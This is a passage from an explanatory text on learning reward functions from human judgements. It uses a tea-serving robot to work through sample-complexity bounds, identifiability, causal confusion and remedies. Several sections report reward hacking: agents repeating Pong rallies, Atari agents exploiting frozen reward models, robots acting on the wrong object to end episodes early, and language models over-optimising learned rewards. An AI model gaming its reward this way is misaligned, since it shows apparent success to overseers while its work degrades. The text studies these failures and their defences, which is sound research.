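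Splitting labels into pairs is useful because it gives the network more ways to learn from the same judgements, but it does not add information. The 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 attempts contain at most 29 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. Similarly, 300 whole-number scores from 0 to 10 contain at most about 1,040 bits, even though they produce 44,850 pairs.

Mistakes reduce these figures sharply. If errors are random, a comparison with an 88% chance of being right gives the learner at most 0.47 bits, and one with a 63% chance gives at most 0.05. Those were the highest and lowest accuracies in Brown and colleagues' online survey, so an hour of comparisons could give nearly ten times as much information for one game as for another.

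Judging the attempts may take only a small part of the total time. Christiano and colleagues' 900 comparisons took less than an hour of human time, and a simulator produced the clips. Amin and colleagues' robots had up to 200 seconds for each item of laundry, so a round of 300 attempts could take almost 17 hours of robot time. When attempts take that long, it is often worth judging each one more slowly and in more detail.

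Progress labels from successful videos need no judgement, but they measure only elapsed time. If the tea robot stops for two minutes to let the dog go by, the labels keep rising even though the robot is making no progress.

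## How many examples are needed, and which ones?

Forty marked deliveries could be far more than the tea robot needs or far too few, depending on how they differ. Regression on scores is the easiest method to analyse, because each scored attempt gives one linear equation in the k unknown weights, one for each feature. Burchfiel and colleagues therefore require at least k linearly independent attempts for a unique answer. An attempt is independent only if its feature totals are not a linear combination of the other attempts' totals.

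### Features that move together

Suppose the robot stops for two minutes to mop up each spill, and nothing else ever makes it late:

| Cups | Spills | Minutes late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

These four attempts contain only two independent equations. A cup is worth 4 points, and a spill together with its two minutes of mopping costs 6. Any weights that satisfy

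w_spill + 2w_late = −6

fit all the scores exactly. The spill could account for the whole loss (−6 and 0) or the lateness could (0 and −3). A thousand more attempts of this kind would not help, because the lateness column would still be exactly twice the spills column.

The difference matters once the robot can be late without spilling, or spill without being late. Suppose it can either walk slowly and arrive three minutes late with a dry floor, or hurry and leave a puddle. Weights of −6 per spill and 0 per minute late favour walking slowly, while weights of 0 per spill and −3 per minute late favour hurrying. One more attempt can settle which weights are right. If the dog blocks the doorway for three minutes, the robot delivers one cup without a spill, and the watchers give it 1 point, then 4 + 3w_late = 1, so the robot loses 1 point for each minute late and 4 for each spill.

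A learner can choose informative examples instead of waiting for them to occur. *CRED* (2026) describes a method in which the robot chooses two trajectories for a person to compare and the environment they take place in. The same path can cross different terrain in a different environment, so changing the environment can separate features that always occur together in the original one.

### How fast the error falls

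With noisy scores, k independent attempts give a unique answer but not an accurate one. El Asri and colleagues proved how quickly the accuracy improves. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, that the attempts are independent, and that the scoring errors average zero and are rarely extreme. If there are enough attempts, then with 95% probability

average squared error of the reward ≤ (λ_max/λ_min) × σ² × (d + 4.6√d + 10.4)/n

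plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts and σ measures the noise in the scores. When d is large, the last factor is roughly d/n, so twice as many features need about twice as many attempts.

The ratio λ_max/λ_min depends on how evenly the examples vary. λ_min is the average square, across the attempts, of the combination of features that varies least. λ_max is the corresponding figure for the features of single states, using the combination that varies most. In the mopping example, twice the spills minus the minutes late is zero in every attempt, so λ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. Partial overlap between features also increases the number of attempts needed. If two features each have an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.9, λ_min is 0.1, compared with 1 if the product averages zero, so the regression needs ten times as many attempts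 for the same guarantee.

An error in the reward matters only through the policy that the robot computes from it. El Asri and colleagues bound the loss from using the learned reward instead of the true one:

average squared loss ≤ 2(C* + Ĉ)/(1 − γ)² × average squared error of the reward

The coefficients C* and Ĉ measure how much the states visited by the truly best policy and the learned policy, respectively, differ from the states over which the reward error was averaged, normally those in the examples. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a hallway that makes up 1% of the example states, its coefficient is at least 20. If the hallway never appears in the examples, the coefficient is infinite.

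The following table shows how many attempts the bound requires for a typical loss of at most one point, ignoring the small remainder. The starting case has three features, with γ = 0.9, σ = 1 point, and the other factors set to 1.

| Case | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,500 |
| Six features instead of three | 11,000 |
| Twice as much noise in the scores | 34,000 |
| Half the permitted loss | 34,000 |
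| Two features overlapping at 0.9 | 85,000 |
| Both policies with a coefficient of 20 | 170,000 |

These numbers are much larger than most tasks need. Nine scored walks were enough to produce a good policy in the satellite-image experiment. The theorem also requires a minimum number of attempts, at least 5,900 for 100 features, so it does not cover El Asri and colleagues' own tests in random worlds, where the error was already shrinking with at most 1,000 attempts. The formula is better for deciding where to put effort than for setting a target number of attempts. In the table, removing the overlap between two features saves far more attempts than halving the noise. However, El Asri and colleagues note that the coefficients for policy drift are hard to estimate in practice.

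The theorem measures drift state by state, which helps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* compares this with measuring drift over whole trajectories, which always gives a larger number, sometimes exponentially larger. Suppose each example has 20 steps, with one of two actions chosen at random at each step, and the new policy always takes the first action. At any one step, that action is only twice as common under the new policy as in the examples, but the full sequence of 20 first actions is about a million times as common.

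### One mark for many steps

A long attempt contains many decisions, but the judge may give it only one mark. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate what this costs when a robot learns from a fixed set of recordings. Each attempt has H steps, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the label is the total reward plus noise. In the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the best possible return takes a number of attempts of order

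H⁴/ε²

and Ren and Xie give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for coverage. The best known lower bound when every step has its own label is of order H³/ε². For a task with 100 steps, a single mark can therefore require about 100 times as many attempts. The judge's workload may not differ much, since labelling every step means giving 100 marks per attempt.

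The worst case in their proof is a simple chain with two actions at each step and no randomness in the robot's movements. Extra examples are needed because all the rewards are added into one number, not because exploring is difficult. Comparing pairs of attempts gives the same dependence on H and ε.

Pass-or-fail labels can require far more attempts if an attempt passes only when every step is right. A lock with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, and a failed attempt rules out just one. Ren and Xie prove that some tasks of this kind need on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps, even if the recordings include both actions equally often at every step. By their bound, a 30-step task can require more than 268 million attempts before the policy's average chance of success is within one-eighth of the best. Carrying tea is easier because many movements succeed,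 and one successful recording shows a complete sequence that works.

### Inside and outside the examples

Burchfiel and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds regardless of how the attempts were collected. It relies on the *convex hull* of the attempts, the set of all weighted averages of their feature totals, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With two features, each attempt is a point on a plane, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

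Let δ be the largest error in any of the judge's scores, and let ε be the largest gap between a given score and the fitted one. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy under the learned reward. If the average feature totals of both policies lie inside the hull, then

true value of π* − true value of π̂ ≤ 2(δ + ε)

The proof takes two steps. For each example, the fitted score is within ε of the judge's score, which is within δ of the true score, so the fitted and true scores differ by at most δ + ε. Any point p in the hull is a weighted average of the examples, p = α₁ψ₁ + … + αₙψₙ, where ψᵢ holds the feature totals of example i. Because scores are linear in the features, the error at p is the same weighted average of the examples' errors:

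true value of p − learned value of p = α₁ × (error on example 1) + … + αₙ × (error on example n)

An average of numbers between −(δ + ε) and δ + ε stays in that range. The second step applies this to both policies:

true value of π* ≤ learned value of π* + (δ + ε)
≤ learned value of π̂ + (δ + ε)
≤ true value of π̂ + 2(δ + ε)

The middle line holds because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward.

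In the earlier regression on four tea attempts, the largest fitting error was a third of a point. If the watchers' scores are accurate to within half a point, the loss inside the hull is at most 2 × (0.5 + 0.33), or about 1.7 points.

However, the guarantee can apply only if at least one example, perhaps through luck, did at least as well as the best policy does on average. The true value of any point in the hull is a weighted average of the examples' true scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The engineer can check whether the learned policy is inside the hull, but not whether the best policy is, because finding the best policy would require the true reward.

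Errors can be larger outside the hull. The four attempts include deliveries of one cup and two cups, each in two minutes and without spills. An ideal delivery of three cups in two minutes is outside the hull, but its feature totals equal twice those of the two-cup attempt minus those of the one-cup attempt. The error could therefore be 2 + 1 = 3 times as large as on a single example, or 2.5 points. In general, if α* and α̂ are the smallest such sums of multipliers, ignoring minus signs, for the two policies, the same proof gives a loss of at most (α* + α̂)(δ + ε). If a policy involves something that never varied in the examples, such as scalding a child, no combination of the examples matches it and there is no bound.

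### Choosing what to ask about

Because the judge does not have to perform the task, the robot can produce attempts to fill gaps in the examples, such as one with four spills and no lateness. However, Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with a given set of feature totals is strongly NP-hard, meaning that unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case, even if the numbers involved are small.

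Their proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a planning problem. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every condition holds. In the planning problem, the agent starts at a randomly chosen condition and picks one of its three parts to satisfy. This adds −1 to that variable's feature if the variable should be true, or +1 if it should be false. The agent then moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses to add +1 or −1 to the same feature. The target is an average total of zero for every feature. If a policy always makes the same choice in the same state, its choice for A can cancel the earlier amounts only if every condition where it picked A needs the same value of A. A policy of this kind that hits the target therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and any solution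 gives such a policy.

The hardness proof applies only to deterministic policies, because a random policy can avoid this restriction by adding +1 on some visits and −1 on others. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, had already shown that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any policy, random or deterministic, reaches a given target. But a random policy may reach the target only on average, and the judge scores individual attempts, which may all be far from it.

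Practical systems usually avoid the problem by choosing from existing attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a comparison is informative when the two options have very different features and the answer is hard to predict. Two identical deliveries meet only the second condition, since the choice between them is random and reveals nothing about the reward.

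A common selection rule, information gain, considers many reward functions that fit the answers so far:

information gain = entropy of their average prediction − average entropy of their separate predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and one predicts a 90% chance that the first delivery will be preferred while the other predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the answer provides on average about which reward function is correct. If both reward functions predict 50%, the answer provides no information about which is correct.

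*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared this rule with two others on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 questions per task and five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random questions with all five. A program answered the questions in these tests. None of the methods predicted the answers well when they came from a crowd of people with differing preferences. The final policies performed similarly whichever active method had supplied the reward.

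Robots can also use a person's demonstrations to decide what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm carrying a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil. From ten demonstrations, the robot estimated which features the person had taught badly, such as the distance to a bystander. It discarded what the demonstrations implied about those features and chose questions by information gain. After five questions, this improved the reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by 13.0% over the usual method, which keeps the misleading information. After ten questions, the improvement was 11.3%.

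In a study with 12 people, this correction and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and combining them helped most. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features, which it would normally have to guess. In simulation, restricting attention to those features eventually limited learning, because a person who compares only the distances to the bystander gives no information about how much closer to the laptop the cup may go in exchange.

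The largest savings come from labelling states that a good policy is likely to visit. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) presents SURE, a method that chooses which states in a fixed set of recordings should receive reward labels. It scores each state by multiplying uncertainty about the reward by how readily the state leads to places that currently look valuable. In a small world with eight features and 48 states, 12 labels chosen this way were enough to reach 95% of the return obtained with every label, while random selection needed 132. Eight features need at least eight independent labels for a unique answer, so there was little room to use fewer than 12.

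The researchers also tested SURE on larger tasks. This table shows the share of states that needed labels to reach the same 95% level:

| Selection rule | Large maze | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty alone | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Random | 2.88% | 7.06% |

In the maze, choosing which states to label by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random, because many uncertain states were far from any good route. The labels were exact rewards for individual states, so the same reduction in labels may not occur when a person marks whole attempts.

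Active choice has been less successful with language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using other models as judges. Actively choosing which pairs of answers to label gave little or no improvement over random choice and took about 20 times as long per round, but it prevented some severe losses of general ability in one of the smaller models. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random samples to work well. They tested only one active method, which selects pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. The model can already predict the outcomes of those pairs most confidently, so the result is weak evidence about selection by information gain.

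### Disasters that never appear

Suppose the robot has made n deliveries without scalding anyone. If the chance of a scald is p on each delivery, and the deliveries are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Forty clean deliveries are therefore consistent with a scald rate as high as about 7%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean deliveries, or more than 28 years at one every five minutes, day and night. A single scald raises the number of deliveries needed to about 4.7 million.

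If a fall downstairs onto somebody scores −1,000, the fast route to the bedroom in the earlier example is better only when such falls happen on fewer than about one trip in 500. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 trips without a fall. If the true rate were one in 500, that many trips would injure about three people on average.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Three million deliveries in a home without children provide almost no evidence about a home with a toddler. Deliveries that share a kitchen and habits are also not fully independent. Retraining changes the policy and therefore the rate, so trials of the old policy are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

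The same arithmetic applies to collecting examples at random. To have a 95% chance of including one example of a one-in-a-million event, the watchers would need about three million attempts. They can instead stage the event in a simulator and mark it there. Merker and colleagues showed all their study's questions in simulation because arbitrary movements are unsafe on a real robot, and a safety filter would hide the bad behaviour that people need to judge. A staged scald can teach the robot how bad scalding is, but not how often the robot would scald someone in the kitchen.

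## Why can an objective that fits every example still be wrong?

If an event never happens in the examples, the examples cannot determine its penalty. A robot that plans with the learned reward may then cause the event whenever doing so saves time. Suppose a vase stands beside the route to the table, and the engineer adds broken vases as a fourth feature to the first regression example. The robot broke no vases in any of the three attempts:

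| Cups | Spills | Minutes | Vases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The weights for cups, spills and minutes are still 4, −6 and −0.5. Any weight for vases fits the scores, because the vase value is zero in every row. Regularisation, the standard remedy, penalises large weights and so sets this one to zero.

Now suppose the robot can deliver three cups in two minutes without a spill by taking a shortcut that knocks over the vase. The learned reward function predicts a score of 12 − 1 + 0 = 11 for this shortcut, which is higher than the best example's score. If the household would deduct 50 points for a broken vase, the shortcut's true score is −39.

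A robot wandering at random might rarely go near the vase, but a planner compares all the routes and picks the one with the highest predicted score. A route can score highest because it is good or because the reward function scores it too high, so planning favours routes with overestimated scores as well as good ones.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A program produces one of three answers, and the learned reward is partly based on something irrelevant:

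| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In this example, optimising harder for the same learned reward first raises quality and then lowers it. The reward correlates strongly with quality (0.88) across the program's ordinary output, where a single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the program draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, mostly because A is chosen over B. With 100 draws, C nearly always appears and has the highest reward, and the average falls to 0.47.

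### Several rewards can fit the same data

Some of the uncertainty about a reward function would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the tea robot gets 3 extra points for picking up a cup and loses 3 when the cup leaves its hand. If every attempt starts and ends with an empty hand, the total is the same as before, so no score for a whole attempt can reveal the change. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which gives each state a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

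R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of rewards, each potential in the middle of the attempt is added once and subtracted once, so these potentials cancel. Only the first and last remain, and both are zero in this example.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. Exact scores for every possible attempt determine the reward function except for shaping of this kind and the rewards of moves that no attempt can reach. Neither exception matters if the robot stays in the same house, because shaping does not change which policy is best and the robot cannot make the unreachable moves. But if the owners later unlock a door, the earlier scores do not constrain the rewards behind it.

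Demonstrations leave more possible objectives open. Suppose a robot stumbles one time in ten when it crosses a rug. If a stumble is worth −10 points and a safe crossing 0, crossing is worth −1 on average. A demonstrator's choices depend only on that average, so they would be the same if a safe crossing were worth −2 and a stumble +8, because 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 is also −1. If someone polishes the floor and the robot now stumbles half the time, crossing is really worth −5, but the second reward function values it at +3. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can take any average value in the new one. Scores for individual attempts avoid this problem because the watchers mark stumbles and safe crossings separately.

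*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results of this kind to continuous states and actions. For one common model of the demonstrator, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the demonstrator never visits.

Comparisons can reveal more when people make mistakes. Error-free comparisons only rank the attempts, but if people err as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their error rate also shows how far apart two attempts are in quality.

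The vase problem is different because the robot can reach the vase. A complete set of scored attempts would include some breakages and so determine the penalty for them. The reward function is wrong because the watchers scored only three of the possible attempts.

### A feature can accompany success without causing it

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, and the networks' inputs included everything needed to work that reward out. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

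| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The objective should reward a smaller distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to reward a lower *signed* difference, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The two measures agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. A policy that keeps lowering the signed difference pushes the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

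In the reaching task, fast joint movements were slightly more common in high-reward states. The trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could, faster than in any of the examples. The learned reward gave this policy an average return of 45.0, compared with only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, not in the reinforcement learning.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Hiding a relevant input also hurt performance. When the network received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

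*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion* and relates it to an error that agents can make even when their reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to fetch the coin. Better labels would not prevent that error, since the reward used in training was already correct.

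### Means can be learned as ends

People often judge a moment by what they expect to come next. Suppose the tea robot waits until somebody wants tea, which takes 100 minutes on average. It then boils the kettle for a minute and loses 1 point for the electricity and noise. In the next minute it serves the tea and earns 100 points. The cycle takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 points a minute.

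People who compare short clips will probably like one that ends with the kettle boiling, because tea is on its way. If the algorithm infers that each minute of boiling is worth 5 points, the robot would earn 5 points a minute by leaving the kettle on forever. Serving tea would earn only (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 points a minute, because it always leads to another long wait. The robot would therefore never serve tea, and the household would lose a point every minute. Any learned reward above 0.99 for a minute of boiling would have the same effect.

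This example has the same structure as one in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026). They distinguish a state's reward from its *value*, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. They prove that if the learned reward includes any fixed proportion of value, however small, the agent will choose the worst possible policy once the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

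Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary comparisons can produce this mixture. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state and judges each by the value of the state it leads to. The learning algorithm treats these choices as judgments of reward, so it gives each state a reward equal to its value plus a constant. They prove that the algorithm learns this reward from unlimited comparisons of single moves, provided the comparisons link all the states. Longer clips produce some mixture of reward and value.

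Potential shaping also gives credit for progress, but it is harmless because the robot later loses that credit. If a boiling kettle has a potential of 5, the robot gains 5 points when boiling starts, gains nothing while it stays there, and loses the 5 points when it moves on. If boiling has a *reward* of 5 instead, the robot can collect 5 points every minute by keeping the kettle boiling.

Mixing the two can even be useful. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better in simulated robotics than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward assigned value to behaviour that usually comes before success, which made learning easier. According to Marklund and colleagues, mixing the two is dangerous when the agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can easily stay in promising states that bring no reward. They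 expect this to happen in more realistic environments but have proved it only for their three-state example.

Human labels have led to a similar problem. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that people tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

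Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of how people's choices reflect what they want will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. People who watch whole deliveries at least see whether the tea arrives, so they need to guess less about what happens next than people who watch two-second clips.

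### Errors can be rare in the examples and common in use

An objective can have a small average error on the examples and still be badly wrong about something that rarely appears in them. Suppose the watchers compare cups left on the table with cups left on the desk 10,000 times, but compare the table with the windowsill only once. If the windowsill's true reward is one point lower than the table's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the watchers will prefer the windowsill in that single comparison. If they do, the best-fitting reward function will rate the windowsill above the table, and the robot will put every cup there. Another million comparisons between the table and the desk would lower the average error further but would not change where the robot puts the cups.

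Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that n comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With high probability, the error in the fitted weights is at most proportional to

√(d/n)

when measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. Yet for some tasks, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, *for every n greater than 1*. In the same setting, a method that marks down poorly represented actions does improve as n grows, provided the data cover the best policy well enough.

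The cause is again that the policy may choose actions that differ from those in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the loss of a reward-maximising policy by the largest error on any action it might choose. Like El Asri and colleagues' bound, this gives no guarantee if the data do not cover those actions. The convex-hull theorem of the previous section avoids this problem by assuming that both the best policy and the learned one stay within the range of the examples.

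### Agents that exploited learned rewards

An agent is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward in ways that make its behaviour worse. Christiano and colleagues reported an early case in their 2017 experiments, when they tested an agent on the video game Pong with all the human feedback given at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once the feedback stopped, the network had to estimate rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and it could overestimate them.

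A year later, Ibarz and colleagues looked for the same problem in nine Atari games. They took reward models from successful training runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models were still being updated with new labels. The predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. Each of these reward models had helped to train a good player, but a new agent could take a different path through the game and find errors in the reward model that the first agent had missed.

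Those networks were small and learned from a few thousand labels, but much larger ones have the same weakness. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies for a drawer task with Robometer, the reward model built from more than a million robot trajectories. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. All five training runs increased both figures. Five runs that instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. Three more runs with Robometer also increased these failures, as did three with RoboReward, which Liang and colleagues had already seen reward actions on the wrong object in cluttered scenes.

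Robometer's standard recipe penalizes the robot for every step and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, this test stopped 89% of the attempts with the wrong object and only 73% of the real successes. The robot could therefore avoid further penalties more reliably by choosing the wrong object. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen it go up and might have been satisfied.

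Language models show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high learned reward goes with real quality early in training, but with superficial features once the model's answers move away from the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality rises and then falls as a model moves further from its starting point.

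Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of labels to this relationship. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judges, and its comparisons trained much smaller reward models. The best achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation mostly exploits errors. Additional labels raise this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the possible improvement by only about 41%.

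### Labelling the agent's latest behaviour

In that analysis, people choose which pairs to compare without knowing what the agent will do later. They can use labels better by judging what the agent has just learned to do. If the tea robot takes the shortcut once and the watchers give it −39, the regression has a fourth equation:

12 − 1 + w_vase = −39

The weight is then exactly −50. If the watchers' scale stops at 0, the weight is −11. That is enough to keep the robot away from a vase it is certain to break, but too little when it only risks breaking the vase, as with the fall downstairs.

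Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, people could mark down each exploit once it became common. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the same remedy for language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a larger model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained a policy on it. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but fourth-round policies stayed above zero at the same distance. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

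Training the reward model on the labels from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. It was also much safer to restart the policy from the original model each round, because a policy that had begun to exploit its reward rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

Tien and colleagues had less success. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time adding ten new attempts and comparing them with one another and with the old ones. The reward model remained very accurate on test comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly. They kept training the same policy and reward model in every cycle, so the difficulty of recovering that Wolf and colleagues describe may explain part of the difference.

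Relabelling also works only after the agent has done what people need to label as poor performance. A household robot would have to break one real vase first, unless it practises in a simulator that includes the vase.

### Asking several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust any behaviour they score differently. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one alone. Using the lowest of their scores worked better when the reward models were larger, and by the fourth round its results were close to those from pooling all the labels.

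Whether an ensemble would protect the vase depends on how the engineer trains it. If regularisation pulls every model's unused weights to zero, all the models predict 11 points for the shortcut. If instead each model starts with a random weight for vases, and training adjusts weights only to reduce errors on the examples, the vase weight never changes, because it has no effect on those errors. Three models that started with vase weights of −3, 1 and 4 would predict 8, 12 and 15 points for the shortcut. Their disagreement shows that the models have learned nothing about vases, and the lowest prediction is below the 10 points for the slow route.

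However, models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in every recording, each model in an ensemble may mistakenly learn the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions.

### Testing a reward before an agent optimises it

Testing a reward model on comparisons it did not train on does not always reveal that its objective is wrong. Tien and colleagues trained reward models that predicted such comparisons accurately but still led to poor behaviour. When they added errors to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

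A more direct test compares the learned reward function with a trusted one. The numbers can differ a great deal because of shaping alone, so the test has to remove its effects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, describe a method called EPIC that does this in two steps. It first adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′ using the average rewards for leaving each of those states, which cancels any potentials. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and converts it into a distance:

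distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC's averages include the rewards for moves between unrelated states, such as a household robot jumping instantly across a room. A learned reward function has not been trained on such moves, so the rewards it gives them may be meaningless. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to restrict the test to moves that are at least nearly possible. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted much better than EPIC how well a policy trained on each learned reward would perform.

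The result also depends on which states the engineer tests. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward network with the true reward, using EPIC:

| States used for the test | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| From the training examples | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| From the optimised policy | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The larger network looks slightly better on the training examples but is clearly worse on the states the policy visited. Nobody knows which states those are until an agent has optimised the reward, at least in simulation. Computing either distance also requires a trusted reward function to compare against, which a household would not have if it needed to learn one.

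When the features form a short list, a simpler check is to look for any that never vary in the examples. The column for broken vases contains only zeros, so any prediction about a route that breaks a vase is a guess. The engineer can show the watchers that route in a simulator before the robot tries it. A network that works from camera images has no such column to check, and may rate a picture of a broken vase as confidently as a picture of a full cup.

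## How can an agent be kept to familiar situations?

The planner chose the vase shortcut because it could compare every route, including routes unlike any the watchers had scored. The simplest safeguard is to allow only plans whose average feature totals lie inside the convex hull of the scored examples, and let the robot pick the one with the highest learned score.

### Staying inside the hull

Burchfiel and colleagues' hull theorem assumes that the best policy overall lies inside the hull. Confining the robot to the hull removes the need for that assumption but weakens the guarantee. The same proof, applied to the best policy in the hull, shows that the robot loses at most 2(δ + ε) compared with that policy, where δ is the largest error in the judge's scores and ε is the largest fitting error. The robot could still lose any amount compared with the best policy overall.

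The three scored attempts, written as (cups, spills, minutes, broken vases), are (3, 0, 4, 0), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0), and the shortcut is (3, 0, 2, 1). Every weighted average of the examples has a zero in the last place, so the rule excludes the shortcut whatever reward the regression gave to broken vases. It even excludes a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the vase, because that plan breaks 0.001 vases on average.

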